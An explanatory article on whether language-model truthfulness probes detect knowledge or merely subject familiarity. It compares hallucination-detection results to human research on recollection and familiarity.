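# Do truthfulness probes read out familiarity rather than knowledge?

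## What truthfulness probes are, and what it would mean for them to read familiarity

A truthfulness probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input and scores whether a statement is true or whether the model's answer is correct. Researchers build these probes because language models produce false statements as fluently and confidently as true ones, which makes them hard to tell apart from the text alone. Many probes do well on their test sets, but researchers disagree about why. The score may depend on what the model has learned about the specific statement or question, or only on how familiar the subject is to the model.

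### How a probe works

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called the hidden state, for each token. LLaMA2-7b, a 2023 model, has 32 layers, and each of its hidden states holds 4,096 numbers. A token's hidden state depends on that token and everything before it, so the state at the last token of "Oranjestad is a city in Aruba" can carry information about the whole sentence.

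A linear probe turns one hidden state into one score. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) uses the standard form:

score = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a single number, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The product w · h multiplies each entry of h by its weight and adds up the results. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of hidden states, and the score depends on how far h lies along it.

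To train the probe, researchers collect examples with known labels, record the hidden state for each at a chosen layer and token, and adjust w and b until the scores are high for the true examples and low for the false ones. A simpler method averages the hidden states of the true examples, averages those of the false ones, and takes the difference as w. Neither method changes the language model or specifies what w should represent, only that it should separate the two groups. If the true examples happen to concern better-known things, w can separate them by fame. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt-Guided Internal States for Hallucination Detection of Large Language Models*, computed the difference of averages separately for six topics in a chat version of LLaMA2-7b. The six directions agreed only in part, with cosine similarities between 0.25 and 0.70 (1 would mean the same direction).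 Adding a prompt that asked whether the statement was correct raised the similarities to between 0.73 and 0.85.

The usual measure of a probe's success is AUROC, the area under the ROC curve. Suppose a probe gives three true statements the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two false ones 0.6 and 0.2. The same probe sorts three of the five correctly with a threshold of 0.5 and four with a threshold of 0.3. The ROC curve covers every threshold by plotting the hit rate (the share of true statements above the threshold) against the false-alarm rate (the share of false statements above it). The area under the curve equals the chance that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one. In the example, the true statement scores higher in five of the six true–false pairs, the exception being 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC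 uses only the ranking of the scores, so it needs no threshold and stays the same if σ is left out. It does depend on the test set, and the same probe gets a higher AUROC when the false statements are more obviously false.

### Statements, answers and bare questions

The best-known early result comes from Azaria and Mitchell (2023), *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, which used statements that researchers wrote and the model only read. The dataset had 6,084 sentences on cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and general science, about half of them false. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier was nonlinear, a small neural network with three hidden layers. They trained it on five topics at a time and tested it on the sixth. At the best layer, its accuracy averaged 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for LLaMA2-7b. The same classifier reached only 54% using sentence representations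 from BERT, an older language model. Azaria and Mitchell concluded that language models internally represent whether a statement is accurate, and that this representation differs from the probability the model gives the sentence.

The numbers could have other explanations. For five of the six topics, Azaria and Mitchell made their false sentences by taking a value from a random row of a table, which gives sentences like "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". A model could tell this sentence from the true one just because its training text paired hydrogen with 1 more often than with 34. With LLaMA2-7b, the classifier reached 92% on cities and 69% on chemical elements, and Azaria and Mitchell guessed that the training text contained more about cities. They also tried the classifier on 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b had written. It labelled roughly 70% of them true, when just under half were. They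 suggested that it might be labelling anything plausible as true.

Many later studies train probes on the model's own answers, where the falsehoods are the model's best guesses rather than random swaps. Right and wrong answers can then differ in length or phrasing, which gives probes new shortcuts. Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, tried to remove these shortcuts by appending the word "True" or "False" to each answer and training the probe to predict whether that word was apt. They balanced the proportions so that neither the answer alone nor the word alone predicted the label. Probes trained on one set of trivia questions then scored AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.74 on a second question set and 0.57 to 0.68 on PopQA, a set rich in obscure subjects. They take this as evidence of a correctness signal that carries over between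 datasets. However, the control may not rule out familiarity. If familiar subjects tend to go with correct answers, a probe that combined the appended word with the subject's familiarity would still beat chance, except on questions for which the sample includes both a right and a wrong answer.

A probe can also predict whether an answer will be right before the model produces it. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) did this using the hidden state at the last token of the question. In models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, a direction found on trivia questions also predicted correctness on questions about cities, birth years and Olympic medals, though it failed on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Familiarity is an obvious candidate for what the probe reads, since the input is only a question. But the model may already have begun to compute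 its answer at that token, so the probe's success does not prove that it reads the subject alone.

### Five signals that usually travel together

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) illustrate the difficulty with Barack Obama and Chicago, which appear together in a great deal of text. A model that has learned this association might complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", which is wrong (he was born in Honolulu). The same association also yields "Chicago" after "Barack Obama studied in the city of", which Cheang and colleagues count as correct. Obama actually studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts, but he taught law in Chicago, so the example works if "taught law" replaces "studied". One association then produces both a right answer and a wrong one, and the hidden states may contain little that a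 probe could use to tell them apart.

At least five signals could lie behind a probe's score.

*Familiarity* is a graded signal of how much the subject resembles what the model met in training, with no detail about the subject itself. Hidden states carry this signal. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, gave four Polish models of 1.5 to 11 billion parameters questions about famous, obscure and invented people and places. A linear probe separated famous names from invented ones at AUROC 0.99 to 1.00, even in the smallest model. The models were much less reliable at recalling facts. Out of 42 famous athletes, they described 0, 2, 10 and 19 fully correctly, from the smallest model to the largest, under strict grading, and 6, 16, 24 and 33 under a more lenient rubric.

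*Association strength* is how strongly training has linked an answer to a subject, whatever the relation between them. For example, Obama is much more strongly associated with Chicago than with Riga.

*Fluency* is the probability the model assigns to a string of words. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) acknowledges that its truth probes may track coherence or likelihood rather than belief, although they rank true statements above false ones with AUROCs of 0.92 and 0.99 in two models. Fluency alone cannot explain every probe's scores. OPT-6.7b assigned a far higher probability to "The Earth is flat" than to "The world is round and rotates", yet Azaria and Mitchell's classifier scored the false statement at 0.03 and the true one at 0.62. But it gave only 0.05 to "Kevin Durant is a basketeer", which they label true but contains a very rare word.

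*Knowledge* here means having learned the specific relation between subject and answer well enough to retrieve it under different wordings. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tests this with four questions per fact, two that ask for the answer given the subject and two that ask for the subject given the answer. It counts a fact as known if most of the model's responses to each question are correct.

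*Truth* is a further step, because a model can learn a falsehood as thoroughly as a fact. The benchmark TruthfulQA tests whether models have absorbed common misconceptions. A model might still come to track truth itself, because false statements tend to occur together. In a corpus of news articles, *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) found that two event mentions from the same article were both false about twice as often as they would be if they were independent. Registering that one claim is false therefore helps a model predict the next one.

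The table shows how an ideal probe for each signal would respond, for a model that has learned where Obama taught but not where he was born.

| Signal | "Obama taught law in Chicago" | The same fact in very odd wording | "Obama was born in Chicago" | "Obama was born in Riga" | A popular myth the model has learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | high | high | high | high | high |
| Association strength | high | high | high | low | high |
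| Fluency | high | low | high | low | high |
| Knowledge | high | high | low | low | high |
| Truth | high | high | low | low | low |

Random swaps produce a test set made up roughly of sentences like the first and the fourth, and we cannot use such a set to separate association, fluency, knowledge and truth.

### Why an ordinary test set flatters a familiarity detector

Familiarity works well for finding errors on a mixed set of questions, because models are right more often about popular subjects. It can't separate true from false among these sentences about Obama, because it is the same for all of them. Mallen, Asai and colleagues measured the effect of popularity in *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022). They built PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions, and used Wikipedia page views to gauge popularity. For the largest GPT-3 model, the correlation between log-popularity and a correct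 answer was about 0.4, and the model answered 19% of the 4,000 least popular questions correctly.

Cheang and colleagues found a steeper gradient in LLaMA-3-8B, which answered 5% of questions correctly in the least popular of three groups of subjects and 52% in the most popular. Suppose a detector had no information about the answers and used only the subject's popularity, labeling every answer about a popular subject right and every other answer wrong. On 100 questions from each of these two groups, it would classify 147 of the 200 answers correctly (52 from the popular group and 95 from the unpopular one), for an accuracy of 73.5% and an AUROC of about 0.79.

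Cheang and colleagues actually ran this test, with page views as the only input. Page views reached an AUROC of 0.87 on errors that owed little to what the model had learned about the subject, but only 0.48, no better than chance, on errors that came from a strong association, like Obama's birth in Chicago. Fluency doesn't provide an independent check either. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports an average rank correlation of 0.70 across 22 models between an entity's page views and the log-probability a model gives its name.

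Frontier models have narrowed the gap between popular and rare facts in some respects. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini-3 could reproduce 95 to 98% of the facts in their benchmark when given the original context, with only a few percentage points between popular and rare facts. When the models had to recall the same facts from ordinary questions, rare ones often trailed by more than 25 points. The size of the confound also varies with the model and the task. In *Beyond Questions* (2026), GPT-5.4 stated more of the available facts about popular entities, but the share of its statements that were correct rose only from 0.76 for the least popular group to 0.79 for the most popular, so a popularity detector would do little to separate its correct statements from its incorrect ones. For DeepSeek V3.2, the same share rose from 0.51 to 0.63.

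### The question and what depends on it

The question is whether a probe still ranks true answers above false ones when their subjects are equally familiar and the answers are equally strongly associated with those subjects. If its AUROC drops to 0.5 on these matched answers, the probe was relying on familiarity or association. If the AUROC does not drop, the probe reads something closer to knowledge, and a partial drop points to a mixture. Knowledge is a fairer standard than truth here, since no probe can recover from hidden states a fact that the model never learned.

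The answer matters for several practical uses. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) lists the decisions developers want to base on a model's signals about its own knowledge: when to refuse, flag a hallucination, look something up, or hand the question to another model. A hallucination detector that reads familiarity would flag correct statements about obscure people and miss false statements about famous ones, such as that Obama was born in Chicago. People presumably ask more about well-known subjects, so the errors it missed would be common in use.

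Training models to abstain has the same weakness. When Cheang and colleagues trained LLaMA-3-8B to refuse questions where it had little information about the subject, it refused 82% of new cases of this kind, but also 29.5% of the questions it had been getting right. When they trained it to refuse association-driven errors, it refused only 33% of new ones. A familiarity signal also does not make a model cautious by itself. Brzezinka counted two refusals in 2,520 answers about athletes, a third of whom did not exist.

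The question also affects the broader claim that language models "know what they don't know". Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that low probe scores were associated with the answer "I don't know" in models that gave it unprompted, and they interpret the probe's direction as capturing confidence as well as correctness. If that confidence is only familiarity, the claim reduces to a much weaker one, that a model can distinguish names it has seen from names it hasn't. That ability wouldn't help it tell whether it knows a famous person's birthplace.

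## Recollection and familiarity in human memory experiments

Psychologists have a similar problem with people, who can recognise something correctly without retrieving anything specific about it. George Mandler gave the standard example in 1980, in which a bus passenger sees a man whose face is familiar but cannot place him. In the version in *The effect of intrinsic image memorability on recollection and familiarity* (Broers and Busch, 2020), seeing the face prompts the passenger to search memory, and the man only feels familiar unless the passenger recollects that he is the butcher from the local supermarket.

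Two-process theories treat recollection and familiarity as different kinds of retrieval. Familiarity is graded, so a face can feel slightly or very familiar. Recollection brings back specific details of an earlier event, such as where or when it happened. Familiarity is enough to answer "Have I met this man?" but not "Is he my butcher or my dentist?", because the butcher and the dentist may be equally familiar.

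### Remember and know

In a typical recognition experiment, people study a list of words and then say "old" or "new" to each word on a longer list that mixes the studied words with unstudied ones, called lures. In 1985 Endel Tulving also asked people, for each "old" answer, whether they remembered something about studying the word or just knew that it had been on the list. In *Consciousness, Control, and Confidence*, Yonelinas (2001) told participants to answer "remember" only if they could, when asked, tell the experimenter what they recollected, such as how the word looked or what they had been thinking when they studied it. They answered "know" when a word seemed old but brought back no details.

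In his first experiment, 18 students studied half of the words with full attention and half while doing a small task with numbers. With full attention, they later answered "remember" to 45% of the studied words and "know" to 38%. With divided attention, the figures were 29% and 45%. People can answer "know" only when they have not answered "remember", so the rise in "know" answers need not mean that familiarity improved. Yonelinas therefore divided the "know" rate by the share of words not answered "remember", which gives .38/(1 − .45) = .69 with full attention and .45/(1 − .29) = .63 with divided attention. By this estimate, distraction reduced both recollection and familiarity, but recollection much more.

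Other manipulations affect recollection and familiarity in varying proportions. In Yonelinas's experiments, thinking about a word's meaning rather than counting its syllables raised recollection by 58% on average and familiarity by 27%. According to Broers and Busch, repeating an item helps both about equally, while rote rehearsal helps familiarity more. Their study used photographs that most people recognise well. The high recognition rates came mostly from recollection, but a few photographs reached them through familiarity alone. A high recognition rate therefore does not show which process produced it, and a high AUROC similarly does not show what a probe reads.

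### Process dissociation

Remember/know reports depend on people's insight into their own memory, and Larry Jacoby wanted a measure that did not. Balota (2026) recounts in *Attention, memory and consciousness* that Jacoby thought no task measures one process alone. Jacoby therefore looked for conditions in which recollection and familiarity would favour opposite answers.

An experiment he published with Woloshyn and Kelley in 1989 illustrates this. Participants read aloud 40 names, such as Sebastian Weisdorf, and learned that none of these people was famous. The participants then judged whether each name on a new list, which included names they had read, was famous. Those who had read the names with full attention were less likely to call them famous than other nonfamous names, while those who had done a second task while reading were more likely to do so. Presumably only the first group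 could recollect where they had seen the names, and so discount the familiarity.

Jacoby's 1991 process dissociation procedure used this opposition to measure recollection and familiarity. Suppose people hear one list of words and then see another on a screen. Let R be the probability that they recollect hearing a given word from the first list, and F the probability that the word is familiar enough for them to accept it.

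On the *inclusion* test, they say "yes" to any word from either list. They accept a heard word if they recollect it, or if they do not recollect it but find it familiar:

inclusion = R + (1 − R)F

On the *exclusion* test, they say "yes" only to words they saw on the screen. If they recollect hearing a word, they reject it. If a word is familiar but they cannot recollect which list it came from, their instructions are to accept it. They therefore wrongly accept a heard word only when it is familiar and recollection fails:

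exclusion = (1 − R)F

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives R = inclusion − exclusion. Dividing the exclusion score by 1 − R gives F = exclusion/(1 − R).

Yonelinas ran this procedure in his third experiment. Eighteen students heard 160 words, rating the pleasantness of 80 and counting the syllables in the other 80. They then saw 60 more words on a screen. Of the words they had rated for pleasantness, they accepted 77% on the inclusion test and 14% on the exclusion test, which gives R = .77 − .14 = .63 and F = .14/.37 = .38. Of the words whose syllables they had counted, they accepted 52% and 18%, so R = .34 and F = .18/.66 = .27.

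These figures need correcting because the students were readier to say "yes" on the inclusion test, where they accepted 19% of entirely new words, than on the exclusion test, where they accepted 11%. This difference inflates R. After adjusting for it, Yonelinas estimated R at .57 and .25. A separate group who gave remember/know reports answered "remember" to 54% and 19% of the same two kinds of words. A third group rated their confidence, and a model of recognition fitted to their ratings gave R values of .50 and .24. The three methods rest on different assumptions, so their agreement is good evidence that R is not an artefact of one procedure.

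### The independence assumption

The formula for F assumes that the two processes are independent, which means that a word is equally likely to be familiar whether or not the person recollects it. Alternatively, every word that people recollect may also be familiar, or no word may be both recollected and familiar. The table applies each assumption to Yonelinas's uncorrected scores.

| Assumed relation between the processes | F, words rated for pleasantness | F, words with syllables counted |
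|---|---|---|
| Independent: exclusion/(1 − R) | .38 | .27 |
| Every recollected word is also familiar: R + exclusion | .77 | .52 |
| No recollected word is also familiar: exclusion | .14 | .18 |

Thinking about meaning raises familiarity if the two processes are independent or if recollected words are always familiar, but lowers it if the processes never overlap. R is .63 and .34 in every row, because the subtraction cancels familiarity however it relates to recollection. Researchers disagree about which relation the remember/know procedure assumes. *Recognition memory for pictorial material in subclinical depression* states that the procedure assumes all recollected items are familiar, while Balota states that it assumes each response reflects only one process.

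Curran and Hintzman challenged independence in 1995 with experiments in which estimates of R and F were correlated. Jacoby and Shrout replied that averaging can produce such correlations. If some words are easier to remember in every way, R and F will rise and fall together across words, even if the processes are independent each time someone sees a particular word. Curran and Hintzman then found that longer study raised R but lowered F, although studying a word for longer should not make it less familiar. Jacoby reproduced this result with their instructions, but it disappeared when he used instructions that discouraged people from producing the first word that came to mind and then checking whether they recognised it.

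Researchers also disagree about whether F measures something automatic, as Jacoby thought. *Some Problems With the Process-Dissociation Approach to Memory* reports that estimates of familiarity changed with the mix of items on the test and with whether people took it under divided attention. On the other side, Balota cites a review of 20 studies in which manipulations such as dividing attention changed R by .24 on average and F by only .002. R and F can therefore behave as separate quantities, but the value of F is less certain than the value of R.

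### False memories from association

Another line of research deliberately creates false memories. Participants hear a list such as "bed, rest, awake, tired, dream", whose words are all associated with a missing word, here "sleep". James Deese introduced the method in 1959 and found that people recalled the missing word up to 44% of the time, depending on the list. He also claimed that the direction of the association mattered, because a list containing "short" could lead people to recall "man", but a list containing "man" did not lead them to recall "short".

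Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott revived the method in 1995, and psychologists now call it the Deese–Roediger–McDermott paradigm. In their first experiment, students heard six lists of 12 words and recalled the missing word 40% of the time. On a later recognition test with 12 studied and 30 unstudied words, most were confident that the missing words had been on the lists. The second experiment used longer lists of 15 words and added the remember/know question. Roediger and McDermott expected mostly "know" answers, because associations should make the missing word familiar without supplying any memory of hearing it. Instead, participants answered "remember" for 72% of the missing words they recognised. In *Norms for word lists that create false memories*, Stadler, Roediger and McDermott tested 36 lists of this kind and found large differences in how well they worked.

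"Sleep" is the human counterpart of Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace, and a detector of association would accept both.

The "remember" answers conflict with the simple account in which familiarity causes the errors and recollection corrects them. Parks, Yonelinas and Wahlheim (2026), in *Towards a unified theory of false memory for similar episodes*, propose that three processes affect responses to lures that resemble studied items. People may falsely recollect details of studying the lure, accept it because it is familiar, or reject it because they recollect what they really studied. Parks and colleagues fitted this model to confidence ratings from 11 published studies. In one, lures more strongly related to the studied words produced more false recollection as well as more false familiarity. In another study of associated word lists, false recollection was effectively zero, although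 the lures were more familiar than new words by about half a standard deviation.

So the same kind of error can occur with or without apparent recollection, and a person's confidence does not show which process they used. In Yonelinas's first experiment, people gave the highest confidence rating to 94% of the words they said they remembered. But people can also give that rating to a lure that is very familiar or that they falsely recollect.

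False recollection also distorts process dissociation. Suppose R is .5 and F is .4, and that people falsely recollect seeing another 10% of the heard words on the screen. The exclusion score is then .10 + .40 × .40 = .26, and the formula gives F = .26/.5 = .52 because it counts the false recollections as familiarity. Payne (2018), in *False memories in recognition memory*, puts the usual rate of false recollection at 0 to 5% and notes that the standard two-process models have no mechanism for it. The distortion is small at that rate, but it is likely to be larger in experiments built around associated lures.

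### The case for a single process

Some researchers doubt that recognition needs two processes, though they accept that remembering and knowing feel different. In their view, each item has a single memory strength, and people answer "remember" when it is high. If people answer "remember" above a strict threshold and "know" between that threshold and a looser one, moving the looser threshold changes the number of "know" answers without affecting "remember" answers. A single process can therefore produce this result. Pratte and Rouder (2012), in *Assessing the Dissociability of Recollection and Familiarity in Recognition Memory*, show that a model of this kind reproduces almost exactly a pattern from two earlier remember/know experiments that seemed to require two processes.

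In their own experiments, they used confidence ratings to estimate recollection and familiarity separately from people's thresholds. In the first experiment, 52 students studied each word either by typing a related word or by counting its vowels. At test, half of the studied words appeared in the same colour and letter case as before, and the other half in a different colour and case. Two-process theory predicts that typing a related word should mainly help recollection and that matching appearance should mainly help familiarity.

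Matching, which was supposed to target familiarity, raised it by 0.17 standard deviations and had no detectable effect on recollection. Typing a related word, which was supposed to target recollection, raised the probability of recollection by .34, but it also raised familiarity by 0.52 standard deviations, three times as much as matching did. A conventional analysis would count the matching result as partial evidence for two processes, but a single memory strength that increases with better study can explain the whole pattern. Pratte and Rouder reached the same conclusion with a more careful analysis that allowed for differences between people and between words.

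Two further experiments required participants to answer within a second of seeing the word, and the estimates of recollection and familiarity again moved together. For words studied by counting vowels, the time limit mainly reduced familiarity, although two-process theorists take recollection to be slower and so would expect it to suffer more.

Matching appearance had such small effects that it was a weak way to separate two processes, so these experiments do not prove that there is only one. The best evidence for two processes comes from patients with brain damage. *Unpacking the Medial Temporal Lobe* (Yonelinas, 2025) describes patients with damage to the hippocampus who had lost recollection but not familiarity, and a patient who had the opposite deficit after surgeons removed part of the nearby perirhinal cortex. A single memory strength cannot easily explain opposite deficits. But the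 anatomy is also disputed, and Balota cites researchers who argue that both regions support both processes.

John Wixted's compromise is that recollection and familiarity both exist, but both are graded, and people add them together before they decide. If a language model also combined two such signals before the layer that a probe reads, the probe's score could depend on both, and we could not tell from the score alone how much each contributed.

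### How far the analogy with language models holds

Participants in these experiments judge whether a word appeared in one study session, whereas a truthfulness probe has to score whether a proposition is true. "Sleep" is a lure in the memory test because it was not on the study list, however often participants have met it elsewhere, while "Obama was born in Chicago" is a lure for the probe because it is false, even if it appeared in the model's training text. A word's appearance on the study list makes "yes" the correct answer, but a proposition's appearance in the training text is only evidence that it is true.

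Familiarity also means something slightly different in these experiments than it does for a model. Participants already know all the words, and studying a word only raises its familiarity above its usual level. Jacoby and Dallas found in 1981 that rare words gain more from a single presentation than common ones, and argued that people judge by this relative change. A model's training has no separate study session, so what matters for a model is its total exposure to a subject.

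Recollection is the concept that applies least well to language models. It is memory for an event, and people know many facts without recollecting how they learned them. The closest equivalent in a language model is knowledge of a specific fact, which the model can have without any memory of the document it came from. Such knowledge may well be graded, since a model could have learned that Obama was born in Hawaii but not in which city. Yonelinas's assumption that recollection either succeeds or fails completely therefore needs to be tested separately in language models. Remember/know reports have no equivalent for a probe, because a probe outputs only a number and cannot indicate what that number is based on.

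Independence is also doubtful, since models tend to know more about familiar subjects. Jacoby and Shrout's point about averaging applies more strongly here, because subjects vary far more in fame than the words in a memory experiment do in memorability. An estimate of F for a probe would mean little unless the subjects were about equally familiar.

The logic of opposition still applies to probes, because it needs neither conscious experience nor a study session. The 1989 experiment on names is the closest human parallel, since its participants answered a question about the world, whether a person was famous, and familiarity misled them. The formula for R also partly applies, because it does not depend on independence, but it requires familiarity to contribute equally to both scores. People can meet this condition by applying two instructions to the same kind of word, but a trained probe has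 fixed weights and takes no instructions. Researchers have to create the conflict through the test items instead, by matching true and false statements for familiarity and association.

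## Probe accuracy on errors sorted by their cause

Some of a model's mistakes are about familiar subjects, so they can be used to test whether a probe reads out familiarity or knowledge. When a model gives Chicago as Obama's birthplace, for example, the subject is as familiar as in any correct answer about him. Cheang and colleagues separated errors like this one from errors about people the model had learned little about, then measured how well probes could tell each kind from correct answers.

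### Sorting errors by their reliance on the subject

Cheang and colleagues took their facts from Wikidata, a public database, and covered a person's father, mother, spouse and date of birth. Each fact has a single answer that is easy to check and harder to guess from a name than, say, nationality. They turned the facts into unfinished sentences such as "The name of the father of [subject] is". Two open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, each completed 12,293 of these sentences.

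To complete such a sentence from what it has learned about the person, a model must carry information from the subject's tokens to the last token, where it predicts what comes next. It does this through attention, the mechanism that lets the hidden state at one token draw on earlier tokens. Cheang and colleagues blocked attention to the subject's tokens and compared the model's output probabilities before and after. Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P is the original distribution, Q is the distribution after blocking and M is the average of the two, then

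JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

where each sum runs over all possible next tokens. The divergence is 0 if blocking changes nothing and 1 if P and Q have no tokens in common.

Suppose a model gives the father's first name as "William" with probability 0.8 and "John" with probability 0.2, and blocking changes these to 0.1 and 0.9. The divergence is about 0.40, so the prediction depended heavily on the subject. If the probabilities instead move only from 0.3 and 0.7 to 0.2 and 0.8, the divergence is about 0.01, and the model was mostly guessing a common name.

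Cheang and colleagues classed a wrong answer as an *associated hallucination* if its divergence was above the average for correct answers, and as an *unassociated hallucination* otherwise. LLaMA-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones. The corresponding figures for Mistral were 3,354, 1,284 and 7,655.

This division differs from an earlier one in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024), which sorted hallucinations by whether the model had the correct answer in its parameters. A model that never learned where Obama was born can still produce an associated hallucination if something it did learn about him led to the wrong answer.

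### Results for each kind of error

Cheang and colleagues trained a separate set of probes for each kind of error, using 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors, and tested them on 200 of each, repeating this with five random splits. They also tried signals that need no access to hidden states, including the probability of the answer and the subject's monthly Wikipedia page views. In a smaller test, they had the model answer each question five times with some randomness and scored how well the answers agreed. The table gives the AUROCs for LLaMA-3-8B.

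| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Attention from the last token to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Hidden states at the subject | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Agreement between repeated answers | 0.84 | 0.62 |

Every signal did much worse on associated errors. At a threshold of 0.5, the last-token probe caught 87% of unassociated errors while wrongly flagging about 8% of correct answers. For associated errors, it caught 60% and wrongly flagged 32%. The last-token probe for Mistral had AUROCs of 0.92 and 0.63. (Cheang and colleagues give two different figures for Mistral's subject probe on unassociated errors, 0.81 and 0.89, but both are far above its 0.57 to 0.59 on associated ones.)

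Page views alone detect unassociated errors nearly as well as the probe does, so most of the probe's success on these errors could come from fame. Page views are useless for detecting associated errors, but the probe still reaches 0.69. Although the probe detects associated errors less well, it beats page views by more on them (0.21, against 0.06 on unassociated errors), which a probe that read only fame could not do.

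These differences don't show how much a probe would add to a detector that already uses the other signals. To measure that, researchers have to train one classifier without the hidden states and another with them. Li, Ma and Wang (2026) did this in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, using a strong baseline that combined the available information about the model's output. Adding hidden states raised AUROC by about 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple-choice ones. These figures are averages over all errors, so the gain could be larger for a minority of them.

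### Popularity, hidden states and refusals

Cheang and colleagues divided the subjects into three groups by page views. In the least popular group, 94% of LLaMA-3-8B's answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. In the most popular group, 34% were unassociated errors and 14% were associated errors. Associated errors, like correct answers, become more common as popularity increases. They make up about 1% of all errors about the least popular people and 29% of errors about the most popular.

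At the subject's tokens, the hidden states had about the same average length (L2 norm) for associated errors as for correct answers, but were about 5% shorter in the middle layers for unassociated errors. Earlier research found that things that appear often in training data tend to produce longer hidden states, so this difference may also reflect familiarity.

Cheang and colleagues measured how similar the last token's hidden states were within each category. In the early layers, the cosine similarity was about 0.9 for every category, since the prompts share most of their wording. By layer 25 it had fallen to about 0.2 for correct answers and associated errors, but only to about 0.5 for unassociated errors. They argue that information about the subject pushes each state in its own direction. When little of that information reaches the last token, the states stay close to what the prompt's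 wording alone would produce, and a probe can learn to recognise states in that region.

They also calculated silhouette coefficients, which range from −1 to 1 and are close to 0 when two groups overlap. The coefficient was 0.40 for unassociated errors against correct answers and 0.002 for associated errors against correct answers. A probe can still be useful when the coefficient is near zero, because the coefficient is calculated over the whole space of hidden states and a probe needs only one direction. The last-token probe found a direction that partly separates associated errors from correct answers.

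Refusal training gave a similar result. The model that learned to refuse unassociated errors refused associated errors (28%) about as often as correct answers (29.5%), a difference of three answers with 200 test items in each category. The model trained to refuse associated errors did not generalize either, refusing only 23.5% of unassociated errors.

### How a single AUROC hides the weakness

Most studies of hallucination detection report one AUROC for all errors. Suppose a share q of the errors in a test set are associated, and a detector gives every answer one fixed score. AUROC is the chance that a random correct answer outranks a random error, and that error is associated with probability q. It follows that

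AUROC (all errors) = q × AUROC (associated) + (1 − q) × AUROC (unassociated)

In LLaMA-3-8B's answers, 1,406 of 8,787 errors were associated, so q is 0.16. With the last-token AUROCs, the formula gives 0.16 × 0.69 + 0.84 × 0.93 = 0.89. Associated errors account for almost half of the pairs that the detector ranks wrongly, but anyone who saw only the 0.89 would think the detector was good. For the most popular subjects, q is 14/48, or 0.29, and the formula gives 0.86. If half of all errors were associated, it would give 0.81.

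These figures are only illustrative, because Cheang and colleagues trained a separate probe for each kind of error and the formula assumes one score for both. A single probe may do worse. When they trained probes on a mixture of both kinds, the AUROC on unassociated errors fell from about 0.9 to about 0.8. The 0.86 for popular subjects is probably also too high because it assumes the probe would still reach 0.93 on unassociated errors. If all the subjects are popular, the probe can no longer gain much from differences in fame.

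Page views do give one fixed score, so the formula applies to them directly, and it yields 0.81 over all errors.

### What the sorting rule builds in

Associated errors are defined as those in which the model relied on the subject more than it does in an average correct answer. As Cheang and colleagues acknowledge, this makes it unsurprising that attention to the subject matters as much for these errors as for correct answers. They also corrupted the hidden states at the subject and at the last token, which the sorting rule does not involve. This had a similar effect on correct answers and associated errors, and a smaller effect on unassociated errors.

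The larger problem is that they sorted the errors but not the correct answers. Many correct answers must fall below the average used as the threshold, but no associated error does. Suppose half of the correct answers do, and a detector registers only whether an answer is above or below the threshold. If it scored every answer below the threshold as correct, it would rank the correct answer above the associated error in half of the pairs and tie in the other half, for an AUROC of 0.75. This is higher than the probe's 0.69, even though the detector would have no information about truth.

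The same detector with its scores reversed would also reach 0.75 on unassociated errors, because half of the correct answers are above the threshold and none of these errors are. So a yes-or-no measure of reliance would give neither test an advantage. A graded measure could do much better on unassociated errors if most of them lie far below the threshold. A fairer comparison would match each error with a correct answer that had the same divergence. If the AUROC on associated errors then fell to 0.5, the 0.69 would have come from the selection.

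The 0.69 is not a chance result, as its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.66 to 0.72. Apart from the selection, it might reflect differences between the four relations, because a probe can easily tell a question about a date from one about a name, and the model may answer one kind correctly more often. It might also reflect real information about correctness. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined wrong answers that Mistral-7B and Qwen-8B had assigned a probability of at least 0.95. On TriviaQA, whose questions mostly concern well-known subjects, the median rank of the right answer among the model's candidates was 6 for Mistral and 5 for Qwen. On PopQA, whose subjects are more obscure, it was 42 and 16. When a model makes a confident error about a famous person, its hidden state may therefore contain some trace of the right answer, which a probe could detect. Cheang and colleagues trained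 each probe on only 2,000 examples, so probes trained on more might detect more of this trace.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) made their conclusion more cautious between versions of their paper. In the first version, *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know*, they wrote that models "do not encode truthfulness in their internal states". The published title has the phrase "mainly reflect knowledge recall rather than truthfulness", which fits an AUROC of 0.69 better.

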